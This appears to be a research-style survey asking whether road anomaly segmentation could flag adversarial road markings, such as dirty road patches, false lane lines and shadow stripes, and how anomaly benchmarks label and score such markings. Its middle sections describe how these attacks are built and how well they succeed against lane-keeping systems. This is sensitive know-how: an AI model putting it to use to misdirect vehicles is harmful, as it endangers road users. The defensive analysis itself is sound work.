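# Can road anomaly segmentation detect adversarial markings on the road?

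## What is road anomaly segmentation, and why might it catch an adversarial marking?

Road anomaly segmentation is the computer vision task of marking every pixel in a vehicle's camera image that shows something outside the categories the vehicle's perception network has learned. Its usual purpose is to detect debris. In *Lost and Found*, the first public dataset devoted to lost cargo, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) cite a 2004 figure of 25,000 crashes a year from road debris in the United States, and about 150 deaths in 2011 in accidents involving lost cargo. Nobody can list in advance everything that may fall off a truck, so a detector has to work on objects missing from its training data.

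An adversarial marking is a flat pattern that somebody paints, sticks or projects on the road to cause errors in a perception network. A car can drive over it without damage, so the danger comes only from those errors. Anomaly detectors are an obvious candidate for a defence because they don't need examples of what they are meant to detect.

### A closed list of classes

Most road anomaly detectors build on semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel one class from a fixed list. For street scenes, the list usually comes from Cityscapes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes video from 50 cities, most of them German, from which annotators labelled 5,000 frames in fine detail. The benchmark uses 19 of the dataset's 30 classes. Eight are people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck,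 train), and the other eleven make up the setting: road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation, sky, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. Annotators put luggage, animals, movable bins and street lights in a group called "void", whose pixels are skipped in training.

For each pixel the network computes one number per class, the logits z₁ to z₁₉. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

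p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

which are all positive and sum to one. The pixel gets the class with the highest probability. The list has no entry for "none of these", so a mattress on the motorway comes out as one or several of the nineteen. This has not gone away with newer networks: Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, still start from the observation that closed-list models misclassify or overlook unknown objects on the road.

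A classifier often gives a wrong label a high probability, which makes the error more harmful. This happens because the probability only compares a class with the other classes on the classifier's list. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may choose one of them with high confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) give a mathematical reason to expect this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They studied networks that are piecewise linear functions, a very common type. Far enough from the training data, such a function stays within a single linear piece. As the input moves farther away, the gap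 between the largest logit and the rest keeps growing, and softmax pushes the top probability towards one.

Because pixel values are limited, that argument alone does not determine how confident a network will be on a real photograph. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. With scores based on the classifiers' own uncertainty, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed on average. The test used whole photographs rather than regions of a street scene.

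A twentieth class for everything else might miss things unlike its training examples. Li and colleagues tested a similar class on a small scale. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They name autonomous driving as a field where good examples of "other" are hard to choose, because the unknown thing differs each time.

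### From score to mask

Data are in-distribution if they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they do not. The line between them is a matter of convention. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) notes that studies normally count test images from the same dataset as in-distribution, although only the training images indisputably qualify. Studies also define "anomaly" differently. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a widely used benchmark, defines it as an object that fits none of the classes in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) uses the word only for rare instances within the known distribution, such as an odd type of vehicle, and calls objects of unknown categories OOD. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without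 knowing which definition the study used.

A detector gives each pixel an anomaly score, which should be higher where the content is less familiar. A threshold then turns the scores into a mask. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the mask as 1 for each out-of-distribution (OOD) pixel and 0 for each in-distribution pixel. One of the oldest scores is 1 minus the pixel's highest softmax probability.

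Suppose a cardboard box, 70 cm wide and 50 cm high, lies in the lane 40 m ahead. In an image from the *Lost and Found* camera (2048 by 1024 pixels, focal length 2,300 pixels), the box covers about 40 by 29 pixels, or one pixel in 1,800. The probabilities in this example are invented. For the asphalt around the box, the network gives "road" 0.99, so the anomaly score is 0.01. For the box itself, it gives "car" 0.45, "wall" 0.30 and smaller amounts to the other classes. The segmentation map therefore labels the box as a car, but the anomaly score is 0.55. This is above a threshold of 0.3, so the anomaly mask shows a small rectangle in the lane and the vehicle can brake.

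If the same network instead labels the box "road" with probability 0.97, the score drops to 0.03, the mask stays empty and the vehicle drives on. A threshold of 0.02 would catch the box, but it would also flag kerbs, shadows and distant signs wherever the probability splits between two legitimate classes. Every detector has to trade missed objects against false alarms, and confident errors make that trade-off worse.

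### From camera to steering wheel

An adversarial marking usually attacks a system other than the anomaly segmenter, such as automated lane centering, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical design of lane centering. The software crops the front camera's image to the road ahead. A neural network finds points on the lane lines, and a further step fits curves through them. A controller plots a path midway between the left and right curves and computes the steering angle needed to follow it. The car then turns its wheels, by at most 0.25 degrees per hundredth of a second in the system studied.

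An adversarial marking interferes with lane detection. If the pattern bends the detected curves to the right, the planned path bends too, and the controller correctly follows that false path to the right. At 45 mph, a single bad frame displaces the car by at most 0.3 mm, so the marking has to keep working from frame to frame as the car's drift changes the camera's view of it.

Some newer systems no longer steer by detected lane lines. Harald Schäfer of comma.ai writes in *Autonomy* that in openpilot, the company's open-source driver assistance system, a network trained on human driving has planned the steering by default since July 2022. Since version 0.9.6, the network has directly predicted the curvature the car should follow, according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.9.7*. To misdirect the car, a marking would have to change that prediction, because there is no intermediate curve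 to distort.

The design that Sato and colleagues describe has no check for unfamiliar content. An anomaly detector would run alongside the lane detector, usually on a separate segmentation network, and its mask would show where the lane detector's output should be trusted less.

### The proposal, and what it runs together

An attacker typically optimises a marking with a program that adjusts the pattern, often over thousands of steps, until the target network makes the desired error. The pattern does not have to resemble anything a road crew would leave, so the finished marking should look unlike ordinary road. A detector that has learned what ordinary road looks like might therefore flag the marking without having seen the attack before.

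Some evidence for the idea comes from image classification. *Anomaly Unveiled* (2024) treats adversarial patches, bounded regions with an optimised pattern, as statistical outliers within a picture. The method cuts the picture into segments, fits a distribution to them and computes each segment's Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean relative to the spread of the data. The distances fell into two clusters, with the patch segments in the higher one. However, the method compares segments only with the rest of the same picture, so it might also flag ordinary road paint, which differs from the asphalt around it.

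In work on road debris, Pinggera and colleagues observe that an earlier detector, which looked for departures from learned road appearance, also flagged harmless flat objects because it had no information about height. This is a nuisance when looking for lost cargo, but it would be useful for detecting markings, which are also flat.

But the proposal treats three properties as one: looking unfamiliar, belonging to no known class, and making a network's output wrong. These often occur together, as with the mattress, but not always.

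Chan and colleagues give a car in a novel colour as an example of what their benchmark does not count as an anomaly, since it looks unfamiliar but is still a car. An image can also look unfamiliar without causing an error. Guérin and colleagues brightened the images of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At a brightness factor of 2, their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a monitor that rejected every brightened image would have discarded about four correct answers for each error it caught. At a factor of 4, accuracy was 37.9%, and most of the answers the same monitor rejected would have been wrong. How unfamiliar an image must look before rejecting it is worthwhile depends on the network.

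A suitcase on the pavement belongs to none of the nineteen classes, but it may not be new to the segmentation network. Cityscapes puts luggage in its void group, so the network may have been trained on many images that contain suitcases but have no label for those pixels. Chan and colleagues list such regions among the cases where the strict definition of an anomaly fails. The segmentation network will mislabel the suitcase because none of its classes is correct. The lane detector is probably unaffected because the lane lines have not moved.

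A network can also fail to detect that something is new because it never learned the features that would distinguish it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its internal features could separate dogs from those classes. The AUROC, the probability that a random unknown image scores above a random known one, was 0.537, where chance is 0.5. Uncertainty scores from ImageNet classifiers did about as badly on photographs of striped textures. That result is not encouraging for detecting road paint this way, though stripes on asphalt are a different case.

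The dirty road patch of Sato and colleagues causes a lane detector to err, but it may not be an anomaly or make a segmentation network uncertain. It imitates a stained road repair, uses only shades of grey, keeps the original lane lines where it covers them, and stays darker than those lines. A person, including a Cityscapes annotator, would call it road. If a segmentation network labelled the patch "road" with probability 0.99, the label would be correct under the network's class list, and an anomaly detector would have no uncertainty to pick up. This example is hypothetical. The disguise was meant for human eyes, and a network may still respond to details that a driver ignores.

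Guérin and colleagues draw a general conclusion from cases of this kind. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where Ω(x) is the true answer, and argue that a safety monitor should reject what lies outside D_f, whether or not it resembles the training data. Their experiments cover 27 OOD datasets, two network designs and six monitors. Good OOD results, they report, can give a false impression of safety, and a ranking of monitors by OOD detection does not reveal which one is best at catching errors. The nine adversarial datasets among the 27 come from standard attacks at default settings, which alter pixels digitally across the whole image, so they say nothing direct about a printed patch on a road. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft landing by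 camera, adopts the same distinction and calls OOD detection a rough proxy at best.

False alarms are also a problem. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises existing road detectors for flagging unfamiliar content that is irrelevant to driving. A detector sensitive enough to catch a disguised patch might also flag many ordinary repairs, and people would soon switch off a system that slowed down for each one.

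So the proposal depends first on the empirical question of whether a flat marking raises the anomaly score above a threshold that ordinary road seldom reaches. If it does, experiments must also test whether an attacker who knows about the detector can design a marking that still misleads the car while keeping the score low.

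## What do adversarial road markings look like to a camera?

An anomaly detector can only respond to what a marking looks like in the camera image, and the published attacks look very different from one another. Attacks on lane detection mostly imitate things that belong on a road, such as a repair, a painted line or a patch of sunlight. Attacks on semantic segmentation mostly use bold, colourful patterns, many of them on billboards rather than on the road.

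### A stained repair

The dirty road patch of Sato and colleagues imitates a grey road repair and stays darker than the lane lines it preserves. It starts as a plain, asphalt-coloured rectangle. The optimisation is only allowed to brighten pixels, so the pattern looks like pale stains on a dark background. In the main experiments, half of the patch had to keep its base colour.

A separate penalty controls how faint the stains are. At the default setting, pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, differ from the original road by 0.033 on average and by about 0.2 at most. Some ordinary dirt on real roads is more noticeable than these stains.

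The patch is also very large, at 24 to 36 m long and 5.4 m wide, which is wider than a 3.6 m highway lane. If the camera from the cardboard box example sits 1.2 m above the road, a 36 m patch that begins 7 m ahead would fill about a sixth of the image, nearly 300 times the area the box fills. A detector that compares each region with the asphalt around it would have hardly any ordinary asphalt in the lane to compare against.

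In their main test, Sato and colleagues attacked the lane centering in OpenPilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. They used 40 ten-second clips from recorded drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads, and attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car moved sideways by 0.735 m on a highway, or 0.285 m on a local road, within the 2.5 seconds that an average driver needs to react. The success rate was 97.5% with the faintest stains and 100% at the two stronger settings, and the mean time to success was at most 0.903 seconds. The test was entirely digital, with software inserting the patch into the recorded frames and shifting the view as the simulated car drifted. The attacker had full knowledge of the lane detector and did not have to evade an anomaly detector.

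*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian et al., 2022) reports that patches generally become weaker as they become harder to notice. But making the dirty road patch fainter had almost no effect on its success rate within the range tested. Length had a much larger effect, and the success rate fell to 66.25% with a patch area 12 m long.

The physical evidence is thinner. Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch on paper at a scale of 1:12 and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. The software's steering command was 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with 23.4 in the digital calculation and 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. The effect held under 12 lighting conditions, from sunset levels to an overcast midday, so the stains still work when printed and filmed, at least in miniature. In a driving simulator, with a patch 70 m long, the car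 hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. A real Toyota Camry hit cardboard boxes in ten runs out of ten, but for those runs the experimenters injected the attack at the lane detector's output, so they never drove a real car over a full-size patch.

The study also tested five defences that alter the image before it reaches the lane detector: JPEG compression, coarser colour values, added random noise, a median blur, and an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Each could lower the attack's success rate, but only at settings that also made the car leave its lane on unmodified roads. At settings that left normal driving unharmed in every scenario, the attack still succeeded in 99 to 100% of cases. Sato and colleagues suspect that such defences mainly disrupt changes too small for people to notice, whereas these stains are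 visible but look innocent. None of the five defences warns of an attack. The autoencoder resembles anomaly detectors that rebuild the road, but those detectors also look for differences between the original and the rebuilt image, which this test did not do.

### White stickers and drawn lines

In 2019 Tencent Keen Security Lab used a much simpler marking against Tesla Autopilot. According to Sato and colleagues, the lab put a straight row of white stickers, less than 5 m long, on a stretch of road without lane lines, and the car followed it as a lane line. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) also reports that other researchers misled a Tesla Model S at night with false lane lines projected from a drone.

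A road that already has lane lines is harder to attack this way. Sato and colleagues drew a solid white line, 10 cm wide and as bright as the real lane lines, across the area their patch would have covered. They tried every combination of end points on a 20 cm grid and kept the most successful line, so the results are close to an upper limit for a single straight line.

| Length of the marked area | Drawn white line | Dirty road patch |
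|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 2.5% | 66.25% |
| 18 m | 13.75% | 82.5% |
| 24 m | 31.25% | 90.75% |
| 36 m | 53.75% | 100% |

A drawn line can do more damage than a dirty patch when the attacker can't look inside the network. Sato and Chen pasted both kinds of marking into 30 clips from a public lane dataset and tested four designs of lane detector. They measured accuracy as the share of lane-line points that the detector placed within 20 pixels of their true position. For one detector, UltraFast, a dirty patch optimised with full access cut accuracy from 87% to 36%. A patch optimised using only the detector's outputs cut it to 83%, and a drawn line, also chosen without inside access, cut it to 58%. The drawn line did more damage than the limited-access patch in three of the four designs.

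These figures describe the detected lines and are a weak guide to where the car would go. A later study, *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022), found that on undisturbed roads, cars using more accurate detectors tended to steer farther from the lane centre. Under attack, it found no significant relation between a detector's accuracy and the car's distance from the centre.

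Adversarial lines can be black as well as white. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) attacks networks that turn a camera image directly into driving commands, by placing generated patterns on flat surfaces in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simplest pattern is a single line. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a related attack by Boloor and colleagues, who used black lines that could be mistaken for skid marks or dirt.

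A false white line is difficult for an anomaly detector because, unlike a stain, it has the colour, width and edges of real road paint, so its pixels may all look normal. Its position relative to the other lines is wrong, but a score computed pixel by pixel may not reflect that.

### Sunlight and shade

The Negative Shadow attack, the subject of *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, puts no material on the road at all. An object beside the road throws a large shadow across it, and gaps in the object let sunlight through as long bright stripes. The paper explains the physics with a standard model of an image,

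I = L ⊙ R,

where L is the light falling on the surface, R is how much of it the surface reflects, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. Paint changes R. The attack changes only L, so the grain of the asphalt should continue unbroken from the shade into the stripe. Ordinary street photographs are full of sunlit gaps in shade, which suggests that the stripes would be among the hardest markings to flag as unfamiliar.

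The 2026 version of *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* reports a search that tested digitally brightened stripes on three lane detectors. All three mistook a stripe for a lane line if it was about as wide as a real one, longer than 10 m and nearly parallel to the lane. The paper attributes this to shadow removal, a preprocessing step that tends to leave bright areas inside a shadow unchanged. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that such a stripe has the shape, direction and contrast of a lane line.

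In the CARLA simulator, a single stripe was not enough to misdirect a car driven by openpilot 0.9.5, which soon went back to following the real lines or the kerb. With two parallel stripes, the car treated the space between them as its lane, and at a stripe length of 35 m the attack succeeded in 93.33% of cases on average over three scenarios. In one field test, held in a controlled area in real sunlight, a Honda Civic running openpilot left its lane and hit cardboard barriers. The stripes were about 14 cm wide and 18.5 m long. The mock lane was only 1.6 m wide, less than half the width of a US highway lane, so the result may not carry over to a normal road.

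According to comma.ai, openpilot's default setting stopped using detected lane lines for steering before version 0.9.5. If these tests used that default, the stripes must have distorted the planned path as well as the lane lines on the display. Newer designs would then be less likely to be immune simply because they have no lane curve for the stripes to bend. Neither this study nor the one on dirty road patches used version 0.9.6 or later, in which the network predicts the steering curvature directly.

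Participants who watched simulated drives missed the stripes in 80% of trials in clear weather and 85% on a wet road. In clear-weather videos without any attack, 86% of trials passed without an alert, close to the rate with the stripes present. The simulated vehicle moved slowly during the attack, at roughly 8 to 10 km/h.

Filtering single images helped little here too. JPEG compression at the lowest quality removed the false lane line in 39 to 45% of cases, while noise and blur removed almost none. A tracker that follows the lane over several frames prevented 58.5 to 68% of the false detections.

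### Colourful patches against segmentation

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues attacked semantic segmentation networks, the kind on which most road anomaly detectors build. They optimised patterns for a billboard, partly with the CARLA simulator, and then tested a printed one outdoors. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that the poster measured 1 by 2 m and hid the target object. Nesti and colleagues, however, found the attacks "notably less effective in the real world" and questioned their practical relevance. A follow-up by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, reports that the effect often stayed within the area around the patch.

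These patches usually stand upright. *CARLA GeAR*, which generates test data for such attacks, puts them on billboards or on the back of a truck. With the same assumed camera as before, a metre of billboard 20 m away is 115 pixels high, while a metre along the road at that distance covers only about 7 rows of pixels. Fine detail that is visible on a billboard is therefore lost on the road, which probably helps explain why lane attacks use long, coarse shapes.

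In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) pasted a square patch of 200 by 200 pixels into the centre of Cityscapes images, without printing it or adjusting it for perspective. The optimisation could choose any valid colour. They made one patch for each of seven segmentation networks and tested every patch on every network. They measured performance by mean intersection over union, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect.

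Each patch lowered the score of the network it targeted. BiSeNetV2's score fell from 0.684 with a patch of random noise to 0.299 with its own patch, and PIDNet-L's fell from 0.900 to 0.791. PIDNet-L's errors included a false stretch of sidewalk in the middle of the road. No patch lowered any other network's score by more than 0.0023 compared with random noise.

Attacks on segmentation can also imitate road content. The patches in *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) look like manhole covers and disturb both segmentation and depth estimation in simulation. A detector that does well on colourful squares may therefore do worse on a patch aimed at the same type of network.

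| Attack | Colour | Edges | Size | Resemblance to normal road | Target network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty road patch | Grey stains on an asphalt tone | Straight outline, irregular stains | 5.4 m by 24–36 m | A dirty repair | Lane detector in OpenPilot |
| Tencent stickers | White | Sharp | Row under 5 m long | A short piece of lane line | Tesla Autopilot's lane detector |
| Drawn line | White | Sharp and straight | 10 cm wide, area up to 36 m long | A lane line | OpenPilot and four other lane detectors |
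| Negative Shadow | Sunlit asphalt in shade | Straight, strong contrast | About 14 cm by 18.5 m in the field test | A lane line or stray sunlight | Three lane detectors and openpilot |
| Billboard of Nesti and colleagues | Colourful | Upright rectangle, busy pattern | 1 by 2 m | None | Street-scene segmentation |
| Square of Shekhar and colleagues | Any | Hard square border, busy pattern | 200 by 200 pixels | None | Seven segmentation networks |

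The failure to transfer matters for the defence because the anomaly segmenter would normally run on a different network from the lane detector under attack. If a pattern tuned to one network has little effect on another, it will probably not cause the intended error in the segmenter. The anomaly score would then depend on the marking's ordinary appearance, which for a dirty road patch means faint stains and a rectangular outline. This inference is uncertain because Shekhar and colleagues tested only segmentation networks. Dirty road patches transferred somewhat better among three versions of OpenPilot's lane detector, at an average rate of 63%.

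## What do the road-anomaly benchmarks count as an anomaly?

Researchers compare road anomaly detectors on a few public benchmarks, in which annotators have marked the pixels a detector should flag. The benchmarks are about lost cargo, stray animals and other unfamiliar objects, not adversarial markings. However, their written rules imply that a flat marking on the road almost always counts as ordinary road, so a detector that flagged a dirty road patch would usually lose points.

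### Road paint is part of the road

Most of the rules refer to the Cityscapes classes. Cordts and colleagues define "road" as the horizontal surfaces on which cars usually drive, "including road markings". The class also continues across painted lines, so a bicycle lane separated from the cars only by a line is road too.

A false lane line counts as road, just like a real one, because the definition doesn't depend on who painted a marking or whether it is accurate. A dirty road patch also counts as road because cars drive on it, as do the bright stripes of the Negative Shadow attack, which are sunlit asphalt.

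The definition also affects training, because a network trained on Cityscapes learns to give white road paint the same label as bare asphalt.

One possible exception is Cityscapes' fallback label "ground", which is for horizontal surfaces that are hard to classify, such as zones that cars and pedestrians share. Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* lists "ground" in the void group, which no evaluation includes. An annotator might choose "ground" for a brightly patterned square, but in the middle of a traffic lane the surface is plainly meant for cars, so "road" is the more natural choice.

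### Lost and Found: a minimum height

Pinggera and colleagues made *Lost and Found* by recording objects lying on the road with a stereo camera. The objects include a wooden pallet, a football, a toy car, a tyre and a square timber. According to the survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), they recorded in the Stuttgart area, in settings such as housing areas, industrial areas and parking lots. The dataset has 112 video sequences from 13 street scenarios. Annotators labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in total, outlining the obstacles finely and the free road coarsely.

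Pinggera and colleagues treat very flat objects, lower than 5 cm, as non-hazardous and exclude them from their results. In one of their example images, they mark a flat piece of wood in a different colour from the pallet and the ball.

It is less clear which thin objects the dataset contains. The paper counts 37 obstacle types, while the survey counts 42 object types in five groups, one called "random non-hazards". A copy of the dataset's label file, DHBW Stuttgart's *Cityscapes labels*, also lists 42 objects, with 35 assigned to the obstacle class and seven to the background, which is neither obstacle nor free road. The seven may well be the non-hazards, but the file identifies objects only by number, so it does not show whether a metal plate is among them. A separate table describes the labels, but the dataset's original website is offline, according to an unofficial mirror on Hugging Face.

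Either way, a sticker is far too thin to count as an obstacle under this rule. An adhesive sheet a third of a millimetre thick is 1/150 of the 5 cm limit. With the *Lost and Found* camera, an object 5 cm high and 20 m away covers about 6 rows of pixels, while the thickness of the sheet would cover about 1/25 of a row. Paint and light add even less height.

### Fishyscapes and RoadAnomaly21: an unknown class

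Other benchmarks count an object of any height as an anomaly if it belongs to none of the classes the network was trained to recognize. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition for three sets of images.

Blum and colleagues made Fishyscapes Static by pasting cut-out objects into Cityscapes images at random sizes and positions. The objects came from twelve classes that Cityscapes lacks, including cats, cows, sofas, boats and aeroplanes. The set has 1,000 hidden test images and 30 public validation images. They did not score background pixels from the void group, because these pixels may also be close to unfamiliar. Fishyscapes Web uses the same method with objects found on the internet. Blum and colleagues planned to renew it every three months so that developers could not tune a detector to a fixed set of objects.

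The third set, Fishyscapes Lost & Found, consists of 100 real photographs for validation and 275 for testing, all from the dataset of Pinggera and colleagues. Blum and colleagues relabelled each whole image, including the buildings, because an object is easier to tell from bare road than from a façade. They also removed the sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes has classes for both. A painted marking would still count as road, but a thin metal plate could count as an anomaly because their written rule has no minimum height. The original results would exclude such a plate under their 5 cm limit.

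The real photographs also serve as a check on the pasted ones, because Blum and colleagues wanted to identify methods that respond to traces of the pasting instead of to the object. For the Web set, they softened the edges of the pasted objects and adjusted brightness and colour to match the scene. The same problem can arise when an adversarial patch is pasted into a picture, as Shekhar and colleagues did with their squares. If an anomaly detector flags such a patch, it may be responding partly to the hard digital border. A printed patch has a border too, but perspective and the camera lens would soften it.

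RoadAnomaly21, one of the two datasets in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, contains 100 photographs from the web. Each shows a different scene with at least one of 26 kinds of anomaly, such as animals, carriages or jet skis. Annotators label anything that fits one of the 19 Cityscapes classes "not anomaly", and anything they cannot clearly assign to one of those classes "anomaly". A third label, "void", covers ambiguous cases and unknown things of little interest, such as mountains, water and street lights. In a photograph of a horse-drawn carriage, the carriage and horses are labelled "anomaly", while the parasols and a chair in the background are labelled "void".

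Chan and colleagues do not count a car in a novel colour as an anomaly, and by the same reasoning a road in a novel colour is still a road. The void label makes this less certain, because annotators also used it where a scene differs so much from Cityscapes that the right class is unclear. They might have labelled a busy, colourful pattern on the road as void too, in which case flagging it would not affect a detector's score.

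Under such a rule, what counts as an anomaly depends on which classes the network learned. In CAOS BDD-Anomaly, another benchmark, the anomalies are motorcycles, bicycles and trains, which its makers excluded from the training images. Chan and colleagues did not use it, partly because Cityscapes contains all three classes.

### RoadObstacle21: a drivable surface

RoadObstacle21, the other dataset in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, has the rule most relevant to markings, which is that only the road is scored. Everything beside the road, including any billboard, is void. The dataset's 327 images show 31 types of object, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on roads in Switzerland and Germany. Chan and colleagues took 222 of the images themselves, and the other 105 come from *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis and colleagues, 2020).

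Annotators had to separate drivable from non-drivable area and label the drivable area "not obstacle". Under the labelling rule, this explicitly includes parts of the road that look different from the rest, so a stain, a repair or a stripe of paint counts as "not obstacle".

Whether a sticker counts is slightly less clear, because the rule also says that every object visually enclosed by the drivable area is an obstacle. *Segment Me If You Can* also describes obstacles more briefly as objects placed on the road. Somebody could argue that a large vinyl sheet is an object the attacker placed there. But the stated purpose of the rule is to find what a car cannot drive over, and a car can drive over a vinyl sheet.

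The images test this rule with cracked asphalt, wet asphalt with leaves on it, gravel, brick and sunlight reflecting off a wet road. Chan and colleagues warn that cracks and leaves may trigger false positives, and that a gravel or wet surface may look different enough from the training images to be mistaken for an anomaly. Such surfaces are probably the closest thing in these benchmarks to adversarial markings. A detector scores well by ignoring cracks and reflections, even though a crack is about as irregular as the stains on a dirty road patch and a reflection can be as bright as a gap in a shadow.

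### LiDAR datasets

More recent work extends anomaly segmentation to LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset recorded with a LiDAR and eight cameras. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), it was the first public dataset for 3D anomaly segmentation. It has 19 validation sequences, 51 test sequences and 2 training sequences without anomalies. The team placed some anomalies, such as a computer monitor, in a controlled area and came across others in normal traffic.

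The labels resemble those of RoadAnomaly21. Things expected on a road are "inlier". Things that were present in training but that the network should ignore, such as parking meters, are "unlabeled". Everything else is "anomaly". The dataset remains in use, for example in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

A flat marking would most likely be an inlier under these labels, since it is part of the road. Its points would also lie in the same plane as the surrounding asphalt, so their positions would not distinguish it from the road.

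### The correct answer on a marking

| Benchmark | What a detector should flag | Correct answer on a flat marking in the lane | If the detector flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Obstacles at least 5 cm high | Free road | False alarm, or unscored if annotators class it with the flat objects |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Objects outside the Cityscapes classes | Background, as part of the road | False alarm |
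| RoadAnomaly21 | Content that fits none of the 19 classes | Not anomaly, possibly void | False alarm, or unscored if void |
| RoadObstacle21 | Objects on the drivable area | Not obstacle | False alarm |
| Spotting the Unexpected | Unexpected objects, as 3D points | Inlier | False alarm |

The published descriptions do not mention adversarial markings, so these answers are interpretations of the written rules. They are reasonable for benchmarks about lost cargo, which should penalise a detector that makes a car brake for stains on the road.

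Researchers use these images mainly for testing, so detectors do not learn directly from the rules to ignore markings. Chan and colleagues keep the labels of their test images private and say that nobody should train on them. But the rules still affect which detectors succeed. A team comparing several designs will tend to publish the one with the best benchmark score, which is unlikely to be one that responds to every odd patch of asphalt. Years of progress on RoadObstacle21 may therefore have made detectors less sensitive to flat patterns. This is a guess about incentives that experiments would need to confirm.

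### How the benchmarks keep score

The usual measures start from precision and recall. At a given threshold, precision is the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. AuPRC is the area under the curve that results,

AuPRC = ∫ precision d(recall),

and many papers report it as "average precision" (AP). A detector with random scores gets an AuPRC about equal to the share of anomalous pixels. That share is roughly 14% in RoadAnomaly21 but only 0.3% in RoadObstacle21, so the same AuPRC is a much greater achievement on the second dataset.

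FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. Blum and colleagues include it because false alarms at high recall matter for safety.

The component-level F1 counts regions instead of pixels. A component is a connected group of pixels with the same label. For each true component k, Chan and colleagues compute an adjusted overlap with the predicted components that touch it,

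sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|,

where P is the union of those predicted components and A contains the pixels of all other true components. Leaving out A means that a prediction covering two neighbouring objects is not penalised for being one region. The detector has found the object if sIoU exceeds a threshold τ. A predicted component is a false positive if at most a share τ of its pixels is truly anomalous. With TP objects found, FN missed and FP false positives,

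F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP).

The benchmark averages this over eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

An invented example shows how the measures differ. The road in an image contains 800,000 normal pixels, including 3,000 in a harmless stain, and a box of 1,000 pixels. The detector gives each stain pixel a score of 0.8, each box pixel 0.6 and each remaining road pixel 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags both the box and the stain.

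- **AuPRC:** As the threshold falls, the stain appears first, with no gain in recall. When the box appears, recall jumps to 1 and precision is 1,000 / 4,000. The AuPRC is 0.25, or 25 as a percentage.
- **FPR95:** Catching the box means flagging the stain as well, which is 3,000 of 800,000 normal pixels, or about 0.4%.
- **Component F1:** The detector finds one object, misses none and raises one false alarm, so F1 = 2 / (2 + 0 + 1) = 0.67.

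If the scores were swapped, so that the box had 0.8 and the stain 0.6, the mask at a threshold of 0.5 would be the same and the vehicle would still brake for the stain. Yet AuPRC would rise to 1 and FPR95 would fall to zero, because a higher threshold would separate the two. The component F1 would also become 1, because the benchmark's default procedure uses the true labels to choose the threshold with the best pixel-level result, whereas a real vehicle has to fix its threshold beforehand.

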